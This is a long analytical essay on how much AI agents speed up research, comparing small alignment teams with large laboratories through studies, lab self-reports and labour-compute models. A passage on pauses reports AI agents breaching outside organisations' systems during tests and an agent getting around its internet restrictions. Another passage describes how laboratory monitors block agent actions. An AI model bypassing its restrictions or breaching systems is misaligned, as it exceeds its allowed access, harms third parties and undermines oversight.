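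The method has another weakness that matters for research. It counts no time when someone reads code or raw answers for half an hour without typing a message, but it counts a single short message as ten minutes. Suppose a task would take six hours by hand, and a researcher instead spends one hour directing an agent and two hours checking the results without typing a message. The speedup estimated from the transcript would be 6x, but the real speedup would be 2x. A team that checks its results properly will have many of these uncounted hours.

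Staff who ran more agents at once tended to have higher factors, and this also roughly holds among the six people other than A. A writes detailed plans with instructions for verification, which sometimes lets agents work alone for one to three hours or more while he starts other sessions. He also keeps a separate copy of the code for each change. In one session, an agent evaluated 23 software tools against a specification after two messages from him. The judge estimated that this work would take a person 785 minutes, which gave a factor of 196x.

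With seven people, the study can't show that concurrency causes the gain. Work that is easy to specify suits both long unattended runs and large time savings, and people who run several agents have more reason to give them optional work. Still, METR thinks the link suggests that trials where developers do one task at a time may understate what AI can do, and it wants future trials to let people work on several at once.

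### More code, fewer finished results

Companies have far more data than METR's seven staff can provide, and their code output has grown much faster than the output of later stages of development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double productivity within a year. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it.

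The company reached that point in the tenth month. In April 2026, the average active developer opened 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using the tools with other developers' output in the same months. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46x. The gain began at about 12% and grew as people used the tools more. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, but He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

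The developers don't seem to have gamed the pull request count, since the typical pull request got larger and longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. But the count doesn't measure the effect on reviewers. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests and only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Software took over much of the reviewing. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, which is reassuring, but it wouldn't show damage that takes longer to appear.

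Automated review may not reduce the burden on human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a survey in which developers who used AI to review code were no more likely than others to find it easy to keep up. In a research team, a similar shift to AI review would mean that people read fewer raw answers while the number of experiments rises, so a count of experiments alone would make the change look like an improvement.

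Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the same loss across more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Those who adopted code completion, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (recorded changes to a project), but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases. In four large app stores, total use of new apps didn't rise.

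Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production needs both the output of the previous stage and human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a very poor replacement for human effort. To see what that implies, take a single stage where code *C* and human effort *H* matter equally at first:

output = (½ *C*^−3 + ½ *H*^−3)^(−1/3)

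The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If both inputs and output start at 1, doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption for this example, and the real model has several stages. For the invented team, code corresponds to finished runs, and human effort corresponds to reading answers and deciding what they mean.

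The developers in this study chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have adopted an agent because they were about to start a big project. But this bias should apply at every stage, so it wouldn't explain why the gain shrinks steadily between lines of code and releases. Releases are also an imperfect measure of value.

Better models may not speed a team up when its people are the bottleneck. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) uses a natural experiment from June 2026, when a US export control directive removed access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of the study's 297 Fable 5 users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores 11 points lower on a standard coding benchmark. Hua compared the Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 (interval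 −1.4 to +4.3). In a separate analysis of six model upgrades, people who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than people who didn't (interval −4.9% to +10.2%).

This is weaker evidence than the title suggests. More than 90% of pull requests were already being merged, so that rate could hardly rise, and in a sample that Hua checked, authors merged 95% of the pull requests themselves. The study also doesn't measure time saved, so its data would look the same if Fable 5 let someone finish the same work earlier in the day. Hua's explanation is that people mostly give agents tasks the older model could already do. That seems likely, and a small team can test it on its own work by giving last month's failed tasks to the new model, instead of assuming each release makes the team faster.

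### A measurement routine for a small team

A team of three can't repeat any of these studies, but it would learn more from about an hour a week of record-keeping than from its impressions. The first thing to record is how people spend their time. For two weeks, and then for one week every quarter, each person notes in half-hour blocks whether they were designing, coding, looking after runs, checking or writing. They also record time spent reading answers and fixing an agent's mistakes. If the team has calendars and code histories from before it used agents, it can roughly reconstruct a week from that period.

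For each task longer than an hour, the person writes down beforehand:

- how long they expect it to take with an agent, and how long by hand
- whether they would do it at all without an agent
- what result would count as finished

Afterwards, researchers also record how many hours of their own attention they spent, including checking, and whether the result held up. Elapsed time isn't a useful measure when several agents run at once.

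With these records, the team can calculate both speed gains. The hours below are invented and cover one week for all three people.

| Activity | Hours in an old week | Speed gain | The old work would take now | Hours in a week now | The new work would take by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code they would write anyway | 48 | 4x | 12 | 20 | 80 |
| Looking after runs | 18 | 3x | 6 | 12 | 36 |
| Checking | 18 | 1x | 18 | 30 | 30 |
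| Design and writing | 36 | 1x | 36 | 52 | 52 |
| Dashboards and other extras | 0 | 20x | 0 | 6 | 120 |
| Total | 120 | | 72 | 120 | 318 |

The gain is 120/72, or 1.67x, on old tasks and 318/120, or 2.65x, on new tasks. Nearly all of the difference comes from six hours spent building dashboards. If the team values the dashboards at the six hours they took, because it wouldn't have built them by hand, the gain on new tasks drops to 204/120, or 1.7x. Knowing whether the team would have done a task at all without the tools is therefore more useful than precise timings.

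The factors of 4x and 3x are still the team's own guesses, and METR's first trial gives good reason to distrust such guesses. The team can check them with a small trial. The team picks tasks that take one to three hours and that it would do by hand if necessary, commits to them, and then flips a coin for each to decide whether an agent may help. The list has to include tasks that people would hate to do by hand, because METR's second trial became unreliable mainly when developers declined to take part or held such tasks back. Everyone also has to finish every task, or at least record the time spent on it.

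Smaller gains take more tasks to detect. If about two thirds of tasks take between half and twice as long as predicted, the team needs roughly 16 tasks in each group to detect a 2x gain reliably, 47 for 1.5x and more than 200 for 1.2x. If the gain is really 2x and each task takes three hours by hand, doing 16 tasks without an agent takes about 24 hours longer than doing them with one. A team can spare that time once or twice a year. Detecting a 1.2x gain isn't worth the effort. If a team sees no clear difference after 32 tasks, the gain on this kind of work is probably well below what the team believed.

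To measure value, the team can borrow METR's question and ask each month how long equally useful work would have taken without AI. METR recommends asking managers instead of the people who did the work. A team of three could ask an outside collaborator or adviser who sees the results but not the amount of code.

Finally, the team counts the results that passed all its checks and the raw answers people read for each. A falling number of answers per result would be the research equivalent of He and colleagues' silent reviewers. The count of results is a fair measure but a noisy one. If the team had 12 in the six months before agents and 18 in the six months after, the ratio is 1.5, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 3.1. That interval includes both no gain and 2.65x. In a grant report, the team could give the 1.67x with its date and the tasks it covers, say that a coin-flip trial supports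 the part about coding, and acknowledge that it has too few results to confirm any of it.

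## What small teams and large laboratories can each use

A safety group inside a large laboratory could keep the same records as the invented team, but its figures would be hard to compare with the team's. Laboratory staff may use models that nobody outside can buy, spend far more on them, and work on systems that other employees maintain. Most of what outsiders know about how laboratories use these tools comes from the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes public evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information".

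### Coding models

For everyday coding, a small team can buy the models that the laboratories sell, though new models sometimes reach customers in stages. According to OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company began the release on 3 September with a limited set of organisations. Paying ChatGPT users and customers of its API, which lets programs query the model, were to follow over the next few days. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking. A delay of a few days hardly affects the invented team, but the refusals could be a nuisance because one of its datasets is code with security holes.

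Laboratory staff can get a new model much earlier than small teams can. In March 2026, before it had announced Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic polled its researchers on how much the model helped them. When METR published its investigation of Anthropic on 5 November, the company had three newer models that it hadn't released. The Indian Express reports that the oldest of them, codenamed Model 2, finished training in July, so it had gone unreleased for at least three months.

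Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) lists Ryan Greenblatt's best guesses about the situation at the start of April. He put the 80% time horizon of the best public models at a bit over an hour and that of the best internal models at a bit under two hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a doubling time of roughly four months for time horizons. At that rate, if the two horizons were 1.1 and 1.9 hours, the internal models would be about three months ahead. This is only a rough indication, because Greenblatt gives no argument for his numbers and had no access to the internal models' scores.

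Some models may never go on sale. METR found one from 2022 that Anthropic still hadn't released. In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) presented 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Outsiders could check the proofs, but they couldn't ask the model their own questions.

Working at a laboratory doesn't guarantee the best coding tool. Greenblatt thought Anthropic's public models might have helped engineers more than OpenAI's internal ones, in which case an outside team could have been getting more help than OpenAI's own staff. He also guessed that Google DeepMind's models were substantially worse at coding, though most of its staff might be using Anthropic's models through a deal over computing power. A commenter disagreed about OpenAI, whose coding models they found smarter on hard engineering and mathematics. These comparisons predate GPT-6 Astra.

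### Open models as coding tools

Open models trail the best proprietary ones by four to eight months, according to external data in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The gap had narrowed over the previous two years. The report covers the general performance of models up to October 2025, so the lag for coding agents in late 2026 could be different. If it were the same, and time horizons doubled every four months, the best open model would have a quarter to half the time horizon of the best proprietary one.

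The invented team can avoid most of this disadvantage by using a proprietary agent to write the code and open models as the subjects of its experiment. An open coding agent is still worth keeping as a backup because it can run on the team's own machines, which suits unpublished data, and it stays the same until the team changes it. It also can't be withdrawn the way Claude Fable 5 was in June.

The lag matters more when the model is the subject of the research. If a form of misbehaviour appears only in the newest proprietary models, a team can't study it by fine-tuning a small open one. The team may be able to prompt the released model, but it can't inspect the model's parameters or compare versions from different stages of training, both of which Anthropic's safety researchers can do.

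### Testing models before release

A few outside organisations do get unreleased models to test for dangerous abilities. Their experience shows roughly the best access an outsider can normally expect. In July 2026, some of these testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they now had far less time with each model, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several testers often had to share one rate-limited API connection.

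METR needs at least a week or two to test a model, so a window of a few days would be too short even for a team with well-tested infrastructure. Sharing a limit on requests with other testers leaves even less time. Suppose the invented team wants to run its 24,000-answer sweep on an unreleased model, and the connection allows 50 requests a minute. The sweep takes eight hours if no one else uses the connection and 32 hours if four testers share it equally. If the team then finds a mistake in its questions, it may not have time to ask them again.

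Testers also complained about costs. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said someone had asked it to build a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark using serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one can cost $50,000 to $100,000, as much as 14 to 28 of the invented team's expensive sweeps. One laboratory suggested that its model could search the open internet for new flaws.

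Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed the short windows and limited connections to companies granting access voluntarily. He said testers therefore "have to stay on their good side". The article is based on a handful of interviews with people who would benefit from better access, and it gives no figures for how common these problems are. Most small alignment teams work with released models and never face such deadlines. But the account is discouraging for teams that want to study a model before its public release, because these testers are already among the outsiders laboratories trust most.

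METR had much deeper access when it investigated Anthropic. For about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, its researchers could interview staff and see data on training, computing and unreleased models. Anthropic could remove confidential material from the published report, and METR said the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR takes no payment for this work, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that AI companies have given it model access and tokens, the units of text used to measure model use.

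Anthropic also plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company. Shirin Ghaffary of Bloomberg reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that these evaluators will have access comparable to employees'. For the chosen organisations, that could solve the problems Axios describes. A three-person team without a record as an evaluator can't count on being chosen.

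### Tokens and compute

The clearest published figure for a laboratory is still the $2,400 a day that OpenAI's median researcher uses at list prices. Over 21 working days, this comes to about $50,000 a month. A three-person team that used AI at the same rate would pay about $150,000 a month. (OpenAI presumably pays much less than list price to run its own models.)

An ordinary user spends far less. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool. In Chen and colleagues' study, an agent running Opus 4.8 cost about $4 an hour in model calls. Running one such agent for 20 hours a week would cost about $350 a month, less than 1% of the OpenAI figure. This is only an estimate, because some users run several agents at once and others pay a flat subscription.

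At $4 an hour, $2,400 pays for 600 agent-hours, or 25 agents working around the clock for a day. No researcher could closely review the work of 25 agents, so either much of this use must be unattended or the agents must use more expensive models and settings. A small team with $50,000 to spare would also need enough well-tested tasks to keep that many agents busy.

A budget like the $3,000 in Kirgis and colleagues' study is a more useful guide for a single project than a laboratory's monthly average, though agents use up that money at very different rates. A team that applies for free credits should also plan a smaller version of the experiment, with fewer seeds or models, that it can afford if the application fails.

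Anthropic has published more about how it divides its computing than about what individual researchers use. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that during one week in July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the company's compute for AI research and development, and about 12% of the compute for research and development done by AI. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes these as conservative estimates. Anjaly Raj's *AI is now building AI* adds Anthropic's caution that compute is an imperfect measure of safety effort, because safety research can take a lot of people's time without needing as much computing as training a frontier model.

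Neither percentage shows how many GPUs a safety researcher can use or how long they wait for them. There is no independent check either. According to Globaia, METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divides compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped this part before METR reached a conclusion.

In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. At $4 an hour each, they would cost an outside customer $120,000 an hour. If each agent doing safety work used as much compute as the others, the 12% share would correspond to about 3,600 agents, while the invented team might have two or three.

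### Tools and know-how

Many of the working methods inside laboratories are available to everyone. A 2025 guide from Anthropic, *How Anthropic teams use Claude Code*, describes staff who write instruction files, save frequently used requests as commands and keep several sessions open for different projects. Customers can do all of this. Its data infrastructure team once gave Claude Code screenshots of its dashboards when a computing cluster had stopped starting new jobs. Claude Code guided the team to the cause, a shortage of network addresses, and supplied the commands to fix it, so the team didn't need a networking specialist. This kind of help should be worth even more to a team that has no specialists to ask. (Anthropic sells the product and chose the examples.)

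A small team can't buy the system around the agent. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a short description of the problem and access to the cluster, and within about two hours Claude had found the faulty setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days. Claude was this fast partly because it could inspect the running jobs and test one setting at a time on the same machines.

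Anthropic's agents also work under monitoring that would be hard for three people to build. A program checks every action before the agent carries it out. Mint reports that this program blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August, or roughly 21,000. A separate system reads transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, of which only about 50 go to a person. The low block rate may not mean that bad actions are rare, since a monitor that missed most of them would also block very few.

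If the hypothetical team's agents made 10,000 decisions a week and the same rate applied, a similar monitor would block something about once every five weeks. The team could hardly tell from so few blocks whether the monitor worked. Its time would therefore be better spent limiting the agents' spending and their access to files and websites, and occasionally running a deliberate test.

Anthropic keeps some of its know-how secret on purpose. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's report in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that explaining exactly what is driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The secrecy also prevents safety teams outside the company from learning from those methods. However,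 Anthropic did publish the code for its automated alignment researchers, which would help such teams.

A better harness may also be becoming less of an advantage. In the UK AI Security Institute's comparison on SWE-bench, the best harness raised the average success rate by almost 40% over a basic one in late 2024, but the gap has since shown signs of narrowing. The institute can't tell whether this is a lasting trend or a result of the benchmark becoming too easy.

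### What the laboratories say about their own speed

Nearly all the figures on how much AI helps inside laboratories come from the companies or rest on data that they supplied. They also measure quite different things:

| Figure | Period | Whose estimate | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8x | Second quarter of 2026, against 2024 | Anthropic, from its code records | Lines of code merged per engineer per day |
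| 4x | March 2026 | Median of 130 Anthropic research staff | Output with Mythos Preview, compared with no AI |
| 1.6x | April 2026 | Greenblatt, from outside | Value of AI help in engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Below 2x | August 2026 | Anthropic, in its Risk Report | Speed of its research, compared with no AI |
| 26% | August 2026 | Anthropic, with AI raters | Share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" |
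| About 12x | October 2026 | Anthropic staff, in Slack polls | Their productivity with the best internal model |
| 1.9x | Since October 2025 | METR, from Anthropic's benchmark scores | Pace at which Anthropic's models improve, compared with before |

Anthropic calls the 8x figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. The 4x figure is more informative because the poll asked about the kinds of projects people would have done anyway, which excluded most work worth doing only because it takes little effort. Anthropic still expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Five months later, its Risk Report said research was significantly faster with AI, but the company did not yet believe it was twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

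Both statements can be true, because someone who produces four times as much code may still have to wait for GPUs and for colleagues to review it. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that its staff now generate far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. The difference may also come from the survey method. In its review of the company's February Risk Report, METR (2026) judged that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. METR called the 12x figure from the Slack polls very weak evidence, since people had answered with little effort and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

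Greenblatt's 1.6x estimates the value engineers gain from AI, measured by how much faster they would have to work without it to be equally happy. He thought the speed gain on today's tasks would be roughly 3x to 20x. He attributes the gap to the shift towards work that AI makes easy, and to code that is sloppier and less well understood. The 1.6x includes planning and meetings with other engineers, and is up from 1.4x at the start of the year. He put the effect on overall AI progress at only 1.15x to 1.2x, since progress also depends on research, computing power and data.

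METR's estimate of a 1.9x acceleration has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. The Haiku 5.5 system card, Anthropic's technical report on that model, gave 1.7x. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but that share is very uncertain. It warned that the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, which might exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had barely sped up. He notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

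The 26% figure uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Anthropic rated its own work from internal records, including Slack messages. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February, and by August more than 90% was at level 3 or above. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such ratings and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky.

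A small team could easily score higher than Anthropic's 26%. In the invented experiment, an agent does most of the work in seven of the eleven steps, or about 64%. If the team weighted each step by the hours people spend on it, the share would be much lower, because reading answers and writing up take days. The two percentages therefore don't show whether the invented team or Anthropic relies more on agents.

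OpenAI reported in September that it had reached its goal of what *Research acceleration* calls an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI used its own measurements and definition, so this result can't be compared with Anthropic's index either.

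Anthropic's strongest results come from tasks with a score. It asks each new model to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 reached about a 3x speed-up in May 2025 and Mythos Preview about 52x in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. The evidence on research judgement is weaker. Anthropic asked models to suggest the next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong approach. A Claude model, acting as judge, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the person's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the person had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

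### Pauses after incidents

Laboratories also had to stop some of their agents in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, during a security test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic found that its models had also breached outside organisations during tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that it halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

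In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around its internet restrictions. The company then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Coding agents can't work without tools, so a pause this broad could take the strongest ones away from the laboratory's own researchers, including its safety researchers.

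It is unclear how much safety research these pauses delayed. A small team that works with released models and fine-tunes open ones on rented GPUs could probably have continued as usual. The outside testers were more exposed because Anthropic's halt covered external evaluations, which may have shortened their time with its models.

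## Whether the engineering gap narrows

Outsiders know too little about the laboratories' budgets and AI models to estimate the engineering gap from published figures. A simple model can still show what would have to be true for the gap to shrink. Those conditions depend on the meaning of "gap", which people use for three quantities that can move in different directions.

### Ratio, difference and reach

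In the earlier example, the laboratory safety group finishes 20 experiments while the hypothetical team finishes 2, a ratio of 10 and a difference of 18. If agents triple the group's output and multiply the team's by five, the counts become 60 and 10. The ratio falls to 6, but the difference grows to 50.

A funder who wants to know what share of the field's results comes from small teams needs the ratio of their output to that of larger groups. The absolute difference matters more when a small team and a larger group work on the same question, because a group that runs 50 more experiments can try most of the obvious variations before the small team has chosen one.

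The third quantity is reach, the set of projects a team can attempt at all. Suppose a project needs 3,000 hours of engineering by hand, and the team can spare only 1,000 before its grant ends. If agents make the engineering four times faster, it takes 750 hours and the team can do it. If they make it only 2.5 times faster, it takes 1,200 hours and remains out of reach. The laboratory could already do the project, so a fourfold speedup closes the gap for this project, regardless of how the ratio changes.

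A small team may be unable to take on a project because it lacks the engineering hours, a necessary skill, the money for enough GPU time, or access to a model. Agents reduce the hours and skills that the team needs, but not the GPU time or model access.

### From more code to more research

In July, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what Anthropic's 8x increase in merged code implies for research. He treats a researcher's output as a product of two things:

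output = *C*^β × *O*^(1 − β)

*C* is the amount of code, *O* is the amount of other work (planning, reading results, writing, talking to colleagues), and β is the share of time the researcher spent coding before AI. Economists call this form a Cobb-Douglas function.

Suppose AI makes coding *M* times faster and changes nothing else. The researcher now has to decide how to divide the day. If *t* is the share of the day spent coding, the output is proportional to

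(*M* × *t*)^β × (1 − *t*)^(1 − β)

The factor *M*^β multiplies every possible choice of *t* equally, so it doesn't affect which choice is best. The best *t* is β, as it was before. The researcher therefore codes for as long as ever, produces *M* times as much code and the same amount of everything else, and the gain in output is

*U* = *M*^β

If researchers spend half their time coding and produce 8 times the code, *U* is 8^0.5, or 2.83. This is a value gain, and the square-root formula METR used to illustrate value gains is the same model with β set to one half. By Kwa's definition, a 2.83x gain means AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything 2.83 times faster.

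He chose one half because it was roughly the median of what the people he asked found reasonable, and he is quite unsure about it. The choice matters a lot, because 8 times the code would give a gain of 1.87x if researchers spent 30% of their time coding and 4.29x if they spent 70%.

### Why substitution hardly matters

Cobb-Douglas fixes the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 1. The higher σ is, the better extra code can replace other work. Nobody knows the true value of σ for AI research.

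One would expect the answer to depend heavily on σ. Kwa found that it doesn't, as long as one starts from the observed increase in code. For each σ, he calculated how much faster coding must have become to produce 8 times the code, if researchers divide their time in the best way:

| σ | Speed gain on coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
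| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

In the first row, extra code is worth little on its own, so researchers move most of their time to other work and must code far faster to produce 8 times the code in the time left. In the last row, code can replace nearly everything, so researchers code almost all day, and a modest speed gain is enough to explain the 8x increase. Both combinations lead to about the same total.

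The near-perfect agreement is partly luck. For σ close to 1, the correction to *M*^β is proportional to

−ln *M* + (ln *M*)² / 2

which is zero when *M* is e², about 7.4, and 8 happens to be close to that. For other values of *M* the agreement is looser. If a small team's code output tripled, the same equations would give a gain of 1.88x at σ = 0.5 and 1.59x at σ = 2, against 1.73x for Cobb-Douglas. That is still a narrow range compared with the effect of changing β.

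Kwa also uses the table to rule out low elasticities, since he doubts that people at Anthropic spend less than 17% of their time coding. But Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 from GitHub data, which in Kwa's model would require coding to be about 270 times faster and to take up 1.5% of people's time. The discrepancy may arise because the two elasticities don't measure quite the same thing, or because people write more code than is useful, in which case the model's starting point is wrong.

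### How much of the 8x is real

Kwa lists several reasons the true gain could be below 2x. One is that AI may use more lines for the same function. In METR's first trial, developers with AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task. At the middle estimate of 1.83, which Kwa calls sketchy, the 8x falls to about 4.4x and the gain to about 2.1x.

Much of the new code may also have little value. Kwa's examples from METR include charting the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. If AI speeds up such low-stakes code far more than important code, the gain from 8 times the code falls to 2.3–2.7x, before correcting for wordiness. Researchers may also write code because it has become fun. The model assumes that people divide their time well, which METR's first trial gives reason to doubt.

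Some omissions make the estimated gain too low. The model counts only AI's help with code. If AI also made the other half of the work 1.3 times faster, the gain would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x.

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x, but he presents it as his own opinion, says that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did, and reports that colleagues disagree. One of them, Nate Rush, suggests that AI's code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave about 2.5 times as much real code and a gain of only 1.6x. In April, Ryan Greenblatt guessed similar figures of 1.55x for all work at Anthropic and 1.75x for research engineering alone. Rush's estimate looks at least as likely as Kwa's, because they disagree about the quality of the code and only Anthropic has the data to settle that.

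When comparing a small team with a laboratory, the exact figure matters less than whether it is the same for both. The calculations below use 2.83x for the laboratory because its derivation is easy to follow.

### Adding staff and compute

Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guesses that the speed of AI research follows

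research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here means how fast people work, and compute means the computing power for experiments. The weights sum to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the speed of research. Ten times the labour alone gives 3.5 times the speed, and ten times the compute alone gives 2.8 times. If AI makes a laboratory's staff 2.83 times faster and its compute stays the same, research becomes 1.77 times faster.

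Greenblatt is unsure about the weights. He finds 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, and the reverse as well.

Now compare the invented team with an invented laboratory group that has 25 times the staff and 1,000 times the compute. If the team's output is 1, the group's is

25^0.55 × 1,000^0.45 = 5.9 × 22.4 ≈ 131

Most of the group's lead over the small team comes from compute. If agents make everyone 2.83 times faster, the team's output rises from 1 to 1.77 and the group's from 131 to 233. The group still produces 131 times as much, but the difference in output grows from 130 to 231.

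The ratio falls only if the small team gains proportionally more. In the model, this could happen if a laboratory researcher spends half their time coding, because colleagues maintain the shared tools, while a member of the small team spends two thirds. The same 8 times as much code then gives the small team a gain of 8^(2/3), or 4x. The team's output becomes 4^0.55, or 2.14, and the ratio falls to 109. The difference is still 231, because the team's extra gain is tiny compared with the group's output.

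How far the ratio falls depends on the weight of compute. The table's last row is for experiments on small models, where compute matters little. Its weights are illustrative and don't come from Greenblatt.

| Weight of labour | Weight of compute | Ratio if both gain 2.83x | Ratio if the small team gains 4x | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 331 | 298 | 10% |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 131 | 109 | 17% |
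| 0.7 | 0.3 | 76 | 59 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 36 | 26 | 27% |

The choice of experiment therefore matters much more than the extra gain from agents. Moving from research with a compute weight of 0.45 to research with a weight of 0.1 cuts the ratio from 131 to 36 without any agents. Halving the ratio of 131 through agents alone would require the small team to gain 10x while the laboratory gained 2.83x.

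### What the formula leaves out

Greenblatt's formula is meant for changes of up to about 30 times. The laboratory has 25 times the staff, which is within that range, but 1,000 times the compute, which is far outside it, so the figure of 131 is a rough illustration and could be off by a large factor. The formula is also meant for algorithmic research at AI companies, and the weights may differ for alignment research.

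The comparison also treats 25 times the staff as equivalent to the same staff working 25 times faster. Redwood Research warns that extra people are worth much less than extra speed. Larger teams have to coordinate, they duplicate work, and some tasks can't be split. If 25 times the staff were worth only 5 times the speed, the ratio would start at 54 and fall to 45 when the small team gained 4x. The lead would be less than half as large, but it would fall by the same percentage.

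A more serious omission is that labour and compute may not replace each other as easily as the formula assumes. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a study of whether AI progress could feed on itself, uses a general version in which the elasticity between the two can take any value, and Cobb-Douglas is the special case of 1. If the elasticity is lower, compute limits how much extra labour can achieve. With equal weights, the general formula is

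output = (½ *K*^ρ + ½ *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where *K* is compute, *L* is labour and ρ is negative when each needs the other. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion* shows how strict the limit can be. With compute fixed and ρ at −0.4, unlimited labour makes research at most 6 times faster. At −1 the maximum is 2 times, and at −0.1 it is 1,024 times.

This changes the comparison because the laboratory group has 40 times as much compute per person. Suppose the small team starts at *K* = *L* = 1, the group starts at *K* = 1,000 and *L* = 25, and ρ is −0.4. The group's output is then about 85 times the team's. If agents make everyone 2.83 times faster, the team's output rises by a factor of 1.59 and the group's by 2.25, so the ratio rises to 119. If agents instead make the team 4 times faster and the group 2.83 times faster, the ratio is 105, still above the original 85.

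If compute limits the research, identical tools can widen the gap, even if the small team gets a clearly larger speed gain. Greenblatt thinks AI research is closer to Cobb-Douglas, where extra labour can partly make up for limited compute. Labour is clearly the limit on the hypothetical team's $75 sweep, and the argument about compute applies much more strongly to the $3,600 version.

None of these formulas measures the value of a team's findings, and one experiment that exposes a flaw in a common method may matter more than the other 131.

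### The case for narrowing

The best argument that the gap narrows is that agents can supply skills a small team lacks. Suppose the invented team needs to split one training job across eight GPUs, and none of its members has ever done this. In a laboratory, a researcher with the same problem can ask a colleague, so an agent saves some time. The small team has no such colleague, and an agent lets it do the task at all. A speedup multiplier doesn't describe this gain well, because the team's previous output on the task was zero.

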